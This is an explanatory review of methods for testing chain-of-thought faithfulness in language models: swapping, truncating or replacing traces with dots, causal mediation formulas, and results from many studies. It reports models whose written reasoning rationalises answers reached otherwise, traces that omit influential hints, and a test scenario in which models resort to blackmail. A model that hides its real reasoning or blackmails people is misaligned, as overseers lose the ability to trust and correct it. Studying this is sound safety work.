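# Choosing substitute reasoning in tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness

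## What it means to swap a model's written reasoning

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. When a question is hard, most current models write some reasoning, called a chain of thought or trace, before the answer. Many models put the trace between two special markers and write the answer after the second. Experimenters split the trace into sentences, as in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), or into lines or paragraphs.

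Developers and safety researchers read a model's reasoning trace to see how it reached its answer and to catch misbehaviour early. The trace is of little use for this if it has no bearing on the answer. One way to test whether it does is to replace all or part of the trace with other text and see whether the answer changes. The test is easy to run because the model generates each token based on the text so far, regardless of who wrote it. A researcher can start the model's turn with any text, known as a prefill, and the model continues from there.

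### Written first, but not necessarily used

A model writes its reasoning before its answer, but Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) warned in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one". A pupil who remembers an answer can still write out correct working because the teacher wants to see it.

Language models can also give answers that their written reasoning did not produce. In the counting experiments of *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), one frontier model began to tally a long string of items, stopped at 93, and then correctly answered 198.

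In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would call an external tool by using a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. In some cases, they could predict this before the model had written any reasoning. When they shifted the activations along the direction that encoded the decision, behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the written reasoning often rationalised the new choice.

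How much a model needs its written reasoning depends heavily on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) probed two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. On exam questions that mostly call for recall, the probes could decode the final answer early in the trace, well before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probes improved only gradually as the reasoning progressed, which suggests that the models needed that reasoning.

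However, a probe that confidently reads an answer from a model's activations may have picked up only the word the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested a probe on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, just before the model named a wrong candidate in its reasoning. The probe recovered the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time, but the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. With another model, task and probe, the final answer was easier to recover than the upcoming candidate, so early decisions may well exist. But a probe shows only that information is present, not whether the model uses it. Settling that requires an intervention, and the trace is the easiest thing to intervene on.

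### Two routes from question to answer

The question can influence a model's answer in two ways. It shapes the reasoning trace, which in turn shapes the answer, and it can also affect the answer directly, because it is still in the model's context when the model answers. Mediation is the part of the question's influence that passes through the trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the question's influence on the answer runs through the trace rather than bypassing it.

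The tools for separating the two routes come from the general theory of cause and effect. Pearl explained them with a medical case in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001). A drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. To isolate the route through aspirin, a researcher would withhold the drug but give each patient as much aspirin as he would have taken with it. To isolate the direct route, the researcher would give the drug but keep each patient's aspirin at the level he took without it. This is mostly impossible with real patients, since nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated. A researcher can easily do it with a language model by running the model on two questions, keeping both traces, and combining either question with either trace.

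Take the question 17 × 24. A model writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408" and answers 408. Let the altered question be 17 × 34, for which the trace ends in 578. Write Y(x, r) for the answer given question x and trace r, with x₀ and r₀ for the original question and its trace, and x₁ and r₁ for the altered question and its trace. Then:

Indirect effect = E[Y(x₀, r₀) − Y(x₀, r₁)]

Direct effect = E[Y(x₀, r₀) − Y(x₁, r₀)]

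E is the average over many questions, and Y must be a number, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) used this form for language models. Pearl subtracts in the opposite order, which reverses the signs.

An answer scores 1 if it is 408 and 0 otherwise. A model that always copies the last number in its trace answers 578 when given 17 × 24 with the trace for 17 × 34, so the indirect effect is 1. It answers 408 when given 17 × 34 with the trace for 17 × 24, so the direct effect is 0. A model that ignores the trace and multiplies on its own has an indirect effect of 0 and a direct effect of 1.

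A model that normally copies from its trace, but starts afresh when the trace does not fit the question, also gets 0 and 1. These are the same scores as a model that never uses its trace, even though this model's answers ordinarily depend on it. The formulas describe exactly what happens under the swap, but much of the argument over these tests is about whether the results also apply to the model's undisturbed behaviour.

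The two effects also don't have to add up to the total effect of changing the question and letting the trace change with it. Pearl showed that they do in linear systems, but a language model is not linear. For example, a model might answer 408 as long as either the question or the trace supports that answer. Changing only one of them would then leave the answer the same, so both effects would be zero, even though changing both together would change the answer.

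For a problem as small as 17 × 24, a model may get the answer directly from the question, without using its written reasoning. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had models answer multiplication problems with no written reasoning. Given ten solved examples, Qwen3.5-397B answered 90.6% of them correctly. Lanham and colleagues had already seen the same tendency with addition problems. The larger the model and the easier the problem, the more often it gave the same answer with and without written reasoning.

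### One multiplication, seven substitutes

Besides the trace for an altered question, researchers have used other substitutes for a model's own reasoning. The table shows the main kinds for the question 17 × 24.

| Substitute | Text between question and answer |
|---|---|
| Trace cut after its first step | 17 × 20 = 340 |
| Dots | . . . . . . . . |
| Planted error | 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 78, total 418 |
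| Rewording | Seventeen twenties make 340 and seventeen fours make 68, which comes to 408 |
| Trace for 17 × 34 | 17 × 30 = 510, 17 × 4 = 68, total 578 |
| Another model's solution | 17 × 25 = 425, and 425 − 17 = 408 |
| Fresh sample from the same model | 10 × 24 = 240, 7 × 24 = 168, total 408 |

The planted error leads to 418, and the trace for 17 × 34 leads to 578. If the model outputs either number, it almost certainly took it from the text. If it outputs the correct answer, 408, it may have ignored the text, or it may have used the text but corrected the error in 17 × 4 = 78.

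The cut trace and the dots withhold information without suggesting a wrong answer. If a model still reaches 408, it evidently doesn't need the missing steps, though it may have used them when they were there. The rewording, the other model's solution and the fresh sample all end in 408, so the answer should stay the same whether or not the model uses the trace. If the answer changes, the cause is something other than the arithmetic, perhaps the style.

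### The experiments of 2023

Systematic work with such substitutes starts with Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at the AI company Anthropic. They tested an assistant with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), tuned on human feedback to be helpful in conversation. They used eight multiple-choice tasks on which they expected explicit reasoning to help. Three were school science. The others were algebra word problems, logic questions from China's civil-service exam, exam questions in 57 subjects, questions that invite common misconceptions, and choosing the right ending for a text.

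For every question, the researchers sampled 100 traces after the opening "Let's think step by step". They then asked for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability the model assigned to each option. The traces averaged four sentences, and 89% had three to six. Accuracy was higher with a trace than without one on seven of the eight tasks. The largest gain was in algebra, from 28% to 43%. On text endings, accuracy fell from 71% to 66%.

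The researchers ran four tests, each to rule out one kind of failure. Two tested for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes when its conclusion is already certain. In one, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer at that point. In the other, they put a mistake into one sentence and had the model rewrite everything after it. If the answer rarely changes, the written reasoning probably did not determine it.

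The third test replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, to check whether a trace helps merely by giving the model more tokens, and so more computation, before it answers. The fourth checked for a hidden code, in which the choice of words carries information that a human reader would miss. A language model reworded the opening sentences of the reasoning without seeing the question, and the assistant continued from there. The researchers mainly counted how often the answer stayed the same for the truncations and mistakes, and measured accuracy for the dots and rewordings. The assistant relied heavily on the trace for some tasks and almost not at all for others.

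Lanham and colleagues considered no single test conclusive. They noted that a trace can influence the answer and still be unfaithful, and that a post-hoc trace can happen to be faithful. They also couldn't independently observe the process inside the model, so they had no way to decide how much weight to give each test.

### Longer traces and conflicting readings

A four-sentence chain of thought leaves a model little room to backtrack, but reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, write far more. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) collected 6,000 traces from the open model Qwen3-8B on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The average trace ran to 8,743 words on the 2024 problems and 9,646 on the 2025 problems, and the median trace had 330 and 405 lines. Even among traces that ended in the correct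 answer, more than three quarters contained at least one moderate to severe backtrack, in which the model retracted a step or restarted a derivation. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), a small model averaged about 7,100 tokens and 24 backtracks per trace on physics problems.

In 2023, a single false sentence was about a quarter of a model's reasoning. In a trace of several hundred lines, it is a tiny fraction, and if it comes early, the model has many later lines in which to catch the error. Results from the older, shorter traces may therefore not carry over to longer ones.

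The choice of substitute can also push the measurement in either direction. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that must decide whether to step into a conversation. Disrupting the format of the reasoning was enough to change their behaviour, so a raw count of changed decisions overstated how much the models depended on the content. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) had Qwen3-4B follow chains of invented facts. When they wrote a different name into one step of the trace, the answer switched to the one implied by the new name in 88.2% of cases. When they left the text alone and replaced the activations at that step with those for the new name, it switched in 76.9%. They take the lower figure as the better measure of reliance, though they concede that only the text edit is visible to the model.

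Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found the opposite error. They put models in a fictional scenario where the models sometimes resort to blackmail, and inserted sentences into the reasoning that might discourage it, such as expressions of doubt. Off-policy sentences, which the model would not plausibly have written at that point, had almost no effect on average, whether they were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in another context. When the researchers instead resampled the model at that point and kept a sentence with the intended meaning, the blackmail rate fell much further, in some cases by 100%.

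*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports a similar conflict within a single experiment, which altered the reasoning traces of nine open models on problems that all nine could solve. The models nearly always recovered from a false mathematical fact; one reply began "Wait, no, that's not quite right." Random characters and unrelated Wikipedia passages also rarely led to wrong answers. A paraphrase that kept the meaning lowered accuracy most consistently, although accuracy stayed fairly high. The false-fact result suggests that the models' answers depend little on the content of their traces, while the paraphrase result suggests that they depend on the wording.

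## What a choice of substitute reasoning fixes

Von Recum and colleagues' false facts and paraphrases gave opposite impressions of the same nine models, yet both results can be correct. Each compares the model's answers after its own reasoning with its answers after some other text, and the size of the difference depends on that other text:

Effect under Q = E[Y(x, r)] − E[Y(x, r′)]

As before, x is the question, r is the model's own trace and Y is a numerical score. The substitute trace, r′, is drawn from a distribution Q, which is the rule for producing substitutes. Q can return the same row of dots every time, change one digit in the model's own trace, or pick at random from thousands of stored traces. The score with the model's own trace is the same whatever the substitute, so tests of one model on one set of questions differ only in the score with the substitute. The effect of replacing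 the reasoning is therefore undefined until Q is specified.

Medical statisticians have the same problem with surgery. *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) considers an operation that several surgeons perform with different results. The average outcome of "surgery", and any claim that it works better than the alternative, then depend on how the hospital assigns patients to surgeons. One solution is to count each surgeon's operation as a separate treatment. Another is to state a distribution over surgeons and report the average outcome under it.

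They illustrate the second solution with a heart disease study of what would happen if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. People who already did so kept their habits. Under one rule, everyone else would exercise for exactly 30 minutes. Under the other, each person's duration would be drawn at random from those of similar people who already exercised enough. Both rules produce "at least 30 minutes", but they are different interventions. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know how an expression of doubt affects a model's answer can insert one stock sentence into every trace, or draw from the doubts that the model itself writes on that question.

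### Natural, controlled and interventional effects

If Q draws from the traces that the model writes for an altered question, the formula gives the indirect effect defined earlier, also called the natural indirect effect. Pearl expressed it as a sum over every value the mediator can take. With the sign reversed to match the formulas used here, it reads:

Indirect effect = Σᵣ E[Y(x₀, r)] · [P(r | x₀) − P(r | x₁)]

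P(r | x) is the probability that the model writes trace r for question x. The model always answers the original question, x₀, and only the mix of traces changes. The altered question, x₁, can be a new problem or the original with a hint added. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds a hint and splits its influence into direct and indirect parts.

In a natural effect, the mediator takes the value it would have taken by itself under one of the two conditions, while in a controlled effect the experimenter picks the value. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when he is on a drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on him, because he takes no aspirin without the drug, so the effect is measured with his aspirin held at zero. It has a controlled direct effect if the experimenter holds his aspirin at a normal dose. A researcher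 who changes the question while holding the trace at one chosen text measures a controlled direct effect, which can be different for every text.

Pearl found no controlled version of the indirect effect, because fixing the mediator at any value leaves the direct route open. Replacing a trace with one chosen text, such as a row of dots, does have a well-defined controlled effect on the answer. But that effect does not measure how much of the question's influence passes through the trace, since the text need not be a response to any question. Paul and colleagues nevertheless use the term "controlled indirect effect" for tests in which GPT-4 wrote the traces for smaller models.

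A randomised interventional effect replaces the trace with a random draw from a stated distribution, such as all of another model's correct solutions. In medicine, this effect is much easier to estimate than a natural effect. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct and indirect effects without special assumptions. VanderWeele and Hernan note that with random draws, randomising both the treatment and its version is enough.

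For language models, the distinction between natural and interventional effects mostly disappears. The answer depends on the question, the text of the trace, and the random numbers used to sample the answer. If these random numbers are independent of the ones that produced the trace, Pearl's condition for estimating a natural effect from experiments holds by design. The natural indirect effect is then the interventional effect with Q set to the model's traces for x₁.

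Moving a trace to another question treats only the trace's text as the mediator. The model recomputes its activations for that text with the new question in its context, so any information about the old question that was in the original activations but not in the words is lost.

When Q consists of the model's own fresh traces for the same question, the two terms of the formula are equal and the effect is zero, however much the model relies on its reasoning. Resampling can be informative only if the researcher sorts the samples, for instance by keeping those that lack a particular claim, or compares individual runs instead of averages.

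### Five effects from one invented model

The model and numbers in this example are invented. When asked for 17 × 24, the model writes out its working, then copies the total as its answer. The total is 408 in 96% of its traces. If the text before the answer contains no total, or the model rejects that text as wrong, it multiplies without written working and gets 408 in 60% of those runs. It rejects a reworded trace in 20% of runs, a trace with a planted error in 30%, and a trace for 17 × 34 in 80%. Otherwise it copies the total from the trace.

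| Substitute | Calculation | Share answering 408 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample from the same model | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Rewording, total 408 | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Dots | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Trace for 17 × 34, total 578 | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Planted error, total 418 | 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

In ordinary use, this model always copies its answer from its trace, yet the measured effects of replacing the trace range from 0 to 0.78. The effect of the dots depends on how well the model multiplies without written working. If it got 96% of answers right without working, the dots would have zero effect, even though it would still copy every total in ordinary use. The trace for 17 × 34 has a smaller effect than the planted error only because its mismatch with the question is easier to detect.

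The measured effect also depends on how answers are scored. With the planted error, the share of correct answers falls by 0.78, but only 0.70 of the answers move to 418. A further 0.12 are failed attempts to multiply without written working, and 0.04 of the answers were wrong to begin with. With fresh samples the average effect is zero, but about 8% of paired runs still disagree if the wrong answers are all different. Counting any change as an effect would therefore give a figure of 8% for a substitute that has no effect.

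### Who writes the text, where it goes and how to score the answer

A designer must decide who writes the substitute, how much of the trace it replaces, where it goes, and whether the model rewrites what follows. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) replaced the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o with a contradiction written by another model, and the agent then rewrote all the later steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how similar the new answer was to the old one, from 0 to 1. The average rating was 0.97 for science questions, 0.94 for general knowledge, and 0.67 for mathematics and logic. In one run, the agent started from a denial that humans cause climate change and still gave almost the same answer.

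The design cannot support Khanzadeh's claim that this result proves much of the reasoning is theatre. Khanzadeh put the contradiction first to give it the greatest chance to spread, but this also gave the agent the rest of the trace to correct it, which it often did. An agent that reasons its way back from a false premise may depend heavily on the steps that correct it. The size of the study is also unclear, since the paper describes 500 questions but bases its overall result on 30 traces.

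The amount of text replaced matters because the model may have written an intermediate result twice, in which case changing one copy leaves the other available. Replacing the whole trace removes both, but then the researcher cannot tell which step mattered. It also matters who writes the substitute text. The researcher can write a sentence with exactly the intended meaning, but it may not resemble the model's writing. A sentence sampled from the model fits better, but the researcher may have to sample many times to get one with the right meaning.

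Accuracy is a simple score, but it misses a change from one wrong answer to another. Probabilities are more sensitive. They can show the effect of an edit that lowers the probability of 408 from 95% to 70%, even though the model's most likely answer stays the same. Macar and colleagues sorted responses in their blackmail scenario into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance, and compared the whole distribution with and without a sentence. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are but not the direction of the shift. For yes-or-no decisions about job candidates, they used the difference in the rate of "yes".

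The most specific score counts an answer only if it changes to a predicted value. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) changes one intermediate value in a computation and uses a program to work out the answer that should follow. Its main analysis scores missing or unreadable answers as failures to follow the edit, which makes the estimated gap larger than leaving them out would. Scoring against a predicted value requires a task where a program can compute the consequences of an edit, which is possible for arithmetic but not for a decision about blackmail.

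### Fixed and regenerated continuations

Suppose a researcher changes "17 × 4 = 68" to "17 × 4 = 78" in the middle of a trace. In a fixed continuation, the later steps stay the same, so the trace still ends in "total 408". If the model copies that total as its answer, the edit appears to have no effect, even though the original run got 408 by adding 68 to 340. In a regenerated continuation, the model writes the later steps itself. It may add 340 and 78 to get 418, or it may correct the 78.

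Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, measured both. LIFT is a method for training models to depend more on their written reasoning. It replaces a step with an irrelevant fact from a collection of about 350,000 Wikidata facts and arithmetic equations. It picks the cluster of facts closest in topic to the original step, takes the fact in that cluster least similar to it, and has the model rewrite that fact in the style of the original. The score for step i is:

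sᵢ = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here q is the question, a is the original answer, and r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the trace with step i replaced. A score of 1 means the edited trace makes the original answer about 2.7 times less likely. The model regenerates everything after step i for the main score, but the later steps stay fixed for what Swaroop and colleagues call static faithfulness. The table gives both scores for models tuned only for accuracy, without LIFT. GSM8K and SVAMP contain arithmetic word problems, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require combining facts.

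| Model | Continuation | GSM8K | SVAMP | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Regenerated | 1.16 | 1.04 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed | 1.10 | 2.05 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | Regenerated | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fixed | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | Regenerated | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-4B | Fixed | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

The regenerated score is higher in seven of the nine comparisons, though often by less than the margin of error. Swaroop and colleagues expect it to be higher because an edit can change the later steps when they are regenerated, whereas a fixed continuation often contains everything the model needs to reach the original answer. They therefore call the fixed score more conservative.

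Mistral-7B on SVAMP is a clear exception. The edit typically made the original answer about 8 times less likely with a fixed continuation, but only about 3 times less likely with a regenerated one. When regenerating, the model may have redone the sum after the irrelevant fact. Regeneration lets an edit affect more of the later reasoning, but it also gives the model more chance to repair that reasoning, and which effect is larger depends on the model and the task.

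Sampling settings also matter. When Swaroop and colleagues generated training data, they raised the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to 1.6 for the Qwen models so that the models would explore new directions instead of recovering the original answer. They also discarded traces that scored below 0.5, where the model typically ignored or corrected the edit, and above 8, where the text was typically incoherent.

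In causal terms, a fixed continuation measures a step's direct effect on the answer, and a regenerated continuation measures its total effect, including its effect through later steps. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) separates these effects using a small artificial agent that takes four steps, each producing a 0 or a 1. The second step retrieves a value. The fourth copies that value 90% of the time and otherwise reverses it. The outcome is the average of the second and fourth steps, and the first and third have no effect. In the run that Mahale analyses, the second and fourth steps both produced a 1, so the outcome was 1.

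Redrawing the retrieved value at random lowers the expected outcome by 0.25 if the fourth step is held at its original value, and by 0.5 if the fourth step can respond. Redrawing the first step and rerunning everything after it also lowers the expected outcome by 0.5, even though the first step does nothing, because the rerun draws a new random value for the retrieval. The same can happen when a researcher edits an early sentence of a trace, regenerates the rest, and compares the result with the single original run. The researcher can avoid this by instead comparing the result with many regenerations that start from the same point with the original sentence intact.

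Mahale's solution is to reuse the original random numbers for the later steps, which makes the measured effect of the idle steps exactly zero. However, about one run in ten also gives exactly zero for the retrieval. In those runs, the fourth step reverses the retrieved value, so the retrieval's direct and indirect influences cancel. Holding the fourth step fixed still reveals a direct effect of 0.25. Redrawing a step also gives zero if the agent always takes the same action there, because the redraw changes nothing. In either case, a zero is not evidence that the step has no influence.

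### Overlap between the substitute and the model's own traces

To compare treatments, statisticians need every kind of patient in the study to have had some chance of receiving each treatment, a condition called overlap or positivity. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, call a joint distribution positive if values that can each occur separately can also occur in every combination. Transplanted reasoning easily violates this condition. The question 17 × 24 and the trace for 17 × 34 are each ordinary, but a model would almost never write that trace when asked for 17 × 24.

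A model gives every token some probability, although many sampling methods discard the least likely ones. Any prefill also yields an answer, so Y(x, r′) always has a value, but it's less clear what that value means. If the aim is to learn how the answer would change had the model reasoned differently, the substitute should be reasoning the model might actually produce for that question. Robins and Richardson acknowledge a related worry, that a patient's outcome under a treatment nobody receives could be "radically" ill-defined, though they don't consider it a great problem in many of their examples.

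A sentence sampled from the same model can still be implausible where it is inserted, because plausibility depends on the preceding text. Macar and colleagues examined the text just before and after each sentence they inserted in the blackmail scenario. Sentences that the same model had written in other contexts had no visible effect on the surrounding reasoning in 27.6% of cases, compared with 24.5% for handwritten sentences and 26.1% for sentences from other models. The figure was only 11.4% for on-policy sentences, which were resampled at the point of insertion.

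Fixed continuations have a similar weakness, because later steps that fit the original sentence may not fit the edited one. Mahale measures this as "pin plausibility", the probability that the agent would have produced the pinned steps itself. In his simulation it was 0.90 when the redrawn value matched the original and 0.10 when it did not. Mahale reports the two figures separately because their average is always close to a half, however reliably the fourth step copies. The low figure is the important one, because only runs in which the value changed contribute to the direct effect.

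Researchers with access to token probabilities can run the same check on any substitute by computing how likely the model was to write it at that point and comparing that probability with those of the model's own sentences of similar length. But a substitute can't always be made highly plausible. A model that multiplies well will hardly ever write "17 × 4 = 78", so a test that plants this error shows how the model handles a mistake it rarely makes.

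## Cutting the reasoning short or replacing it with filler

A researcher who doesn't want to put implausible text into a trace can take text out instead. Two of the four tests by Lanham and colleagues do this. The early answering test cuts the reasoning short, and the filler test replaces it with dots. Researchers still use both; for example, *CASE* (2026), which presents a method for making written reasoning more faithful, reports a score from each.

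### Early answering

For a four-sentence trace, Lanham and colleagues made five versions: an empty one, the first sentence, the first two, the first three, and the complete trace. They wrote the start of the model's reply so that it only had to add the letter of an option, then checked whether that letter matched the one it gave after the complete trace.

To turn these checks into a score, Lanham and colleagues plotted the share of matching answers against the share of the trace that the model had seen. The curve always ends at 100%, because the complete trace is compared with itself at that point. The score is the area over the curve, meaning the area between the curve and the 100% line. If the match rates for the five versions were 40%, 50%, 60%, 90% and 100%, the area under the curve would be 0.675 and the area over it 0.325. A model that gives its final answer from the start scores 0,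 and one that reaches it only at the end of a long trace scores close to 1. They calculated the area separately for each trace length and weighted the results by how common each length was.

| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy gain from the trace (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (57 exam subjects) | 0.12 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text endings) | 0.12 | −4.7 |
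| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.8 |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three school science tasks. This rate has little to do with how much the reasoning improves accuracy. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, which can happen when about as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

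The score also depends on how well the model can answer without the missing text. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the model with 175 billion. The larger model may have been able to answer more of the questions without reasoning.

Early answering is a poor guide to which steps matter, because it never removes an early step while keeping the later ones. Swaroop and colleagues, who use a version based on probabilities, write the score for step i as:

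sᵢ = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Here a is the original answer, q is the question and r is the full trace. As they point out, this measures the combined importance of step i and everything after it.

Suppose a model can do only one operation without writing it down. If the trace for 17 × 24 stops after "17 × 20 = 340", the model still has to multiply 17 by 4 and add the result, so it fails. If the trace stops after "17 × 4 = 68", it only has to add, so it succeeds. The curve jumps at the second step, although the first was just as necessary. On AQuA, the answers rarely matched the full-trace answer before the last two steps. The model evidently needed those steps, but we can't tell from the curve how much they depended on the earlier ones. Part of the late rise is also trivial, since the model almost always stated its answer near the end of the trace.

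Cutting the reasoning short puts the model in an unusual situation, because it normally finishes its working and states a conclusion before it answers. If the reasoning stops at "17 × 20 = 340", a model that usually copies the last number may answer 340, even if it could have finished the calculation.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, cut off a third of each explanation, which can leave a broken or nonsensical sentence. They warn that the model's confidence may then fall because the text is unusual. Cutting between sentences avoids the broken sentence but still leaves the argument unfinished. Swaroop and colleagues chose truncation as an extra check because it inserts no unnatural step. All the remaining reasoning is the model's own, although the model must then answer from an incomplete argument.

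### Dots in place of reasoning

To test whether extra tokens alone would improve accuracy, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with repetitions of a space followed by three periods. For each question, they measured accuracy with filler of different lengths, from zero tokens up to the length of the longest of the question's 100 reasoning traces, in steps of five tokens.

Accuracy didn't rise on any task. On TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA it fell slightly with longer strings of filler. One suggested explanation is that such strings might be unlike the text the model was trained on.

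Later researchers turned the same replacement into a measure of reliance on the trace. *CASE* defines it as the share of questions on which the answer changes:

FT = (1/M) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ(dots) ≠ ŷᵢ]

M is the number of questions (500 here), ŷᵢ is the answer after the model's own trace, and ŷᵢ(dots) is the answer after the dots. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. Lanham and colleagues compared answers after dots with answers given without reasoning, whereas this score compares them with answers after the original reasoning. If the dots confuse the model into changing its answer, the score goes up, and this can be mistaken for reliance on the original reasoning.

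Zaman and Srivastava tested whether scores of this kind can tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. They told one copy of a model that Rihanna is a researcher and another copy that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. For the first copy, a good measure should give a higher score to the explanation that mentions a researcher than to the one that mentions a lawyer. Random guessing would pick the right explanation half the time.

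In the first version of the paper, the filler measure replaced every character of the explanation with three dots. On simple fact checks, it ranked 82% of pairs correctly with Qwen2.5-7B but only 28% with Gemma-2-9B. Early answering ranked 75% and 42% correctly. On questions that combine several facts, neither measure did significantly better than chance with either model.

These explanations were synthetic. When Qwen wrote its own, the filler measure scored between 48% and 54% on all four tasks. The 82% also depended on measuring changes in probability. When only changed answers counted, the measure ranked fewer than 1% of pairs correctly, because the answer rarely changed and ties counted as failures.

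The published version is more favourable to filler. Zaman and Srivastava found that filler performed best overall among the measures they tested, though results varied with the task and the model. They also found that filler gives more reliable measurements when it doesn't repeat, so in their later paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, they replaced the entire trace with a single "...". A single ellipsis probably works better because writers use one to mark an omission, whereas hundreds in a row are rare in ordinary text.

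One study tested traces that many researchers would call unfaithful because they never mentioned a hint in the prompt that had switched the model's answer. It left the hint in place, replaced each trace with a single ellipsis, and counted the trace as faithful if the answer changed. With small models, the answer changed for more than 20% of the traces in many settings, and for as many as 60% in one. With Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, the figure reached 72%.

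The result depended heavily on the hint. The 72% came from a subtle hint, in which black squares marked the correct option in solved examples and the suggested option in the question. When the prompt's metadata gave the answer, the two larger models almost always kept it, except for Qwen3-32B on one dataset. A model can read that kind of hint straight from the prompt, with or without a trace. Where the answer changed, something in the trace had affected it, but the trace may still have been a poor description of how the model reached its answer.

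Replacing reasoning with even a single token can give a different result from deleting it. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B to solve two word problems in one reply, with a penalty if its reasoning about the first contained material relevant to the second. The model got 96.5% of the second problems right. Deleting its reasoning about the first problem lowered this to 94.4%, but putting one random token in its place restored the accuracy, so the drop came from leaving the space empty rather than from losing the content of the reasoning.

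### Newer models and filler

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered directly, but warned against assuming the same of larger models. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, later found measurable gains from filler in models from Claude 3 Opus onwards. Without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems. It solved 51% with the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler, and 50% with repeated ellipses similar to those used in 2023.

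Other researchers have found larger gains. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave two open models short systems of equations and nearly doubled their accuracy by adding filler before the answer. Results vary widely, as the table shows.

| Study | Model | Task | Correct without filler | Correct with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brauer and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | Systems of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% |
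| Brauer and colleagues | Kimi K2 | Systems of equations | 18.4% | 36.4% |
| Greenblatt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Arithmetic | 43.2% | 56.8% |
| Greenblatt | GPT-5.2 | Arithmetic | 25.0% | 26.2% |
| Greenblatt | Gemini 3 Pro | Arithmetic | 53.2% | 31.8% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | Four-digit multiplication | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | GLM-5 | Four-digit multiplication | 42.2% | 39.2% |

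When Greenblatt repeated the problem ten times instead of adding filler numbers, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose to 68.3%, so its drop with filler numbers doesn't mean that it can't use extra tokens.

The kind of filler matters for other models too. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that characters such as spaces, periods and dashes raised scores on multiple-choice questions by up to 12.4 points. But more than 64 padding tokens, which software normally uses to fill out short inputs, severely lowered accuracy in three of the four models. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests, lists of animals or colours cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy at multiplication to almost zero, because it wrote at length instead of using the short answer format.

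All the results in the table come from prompts with five or ten solved examples, which the usual filler test doesn't include. Such examples can reverse the effect of filler. Random numbers and the digits of pi lowered Qwen3-235B's multiplication accuracy with no examples but raised it with ten.

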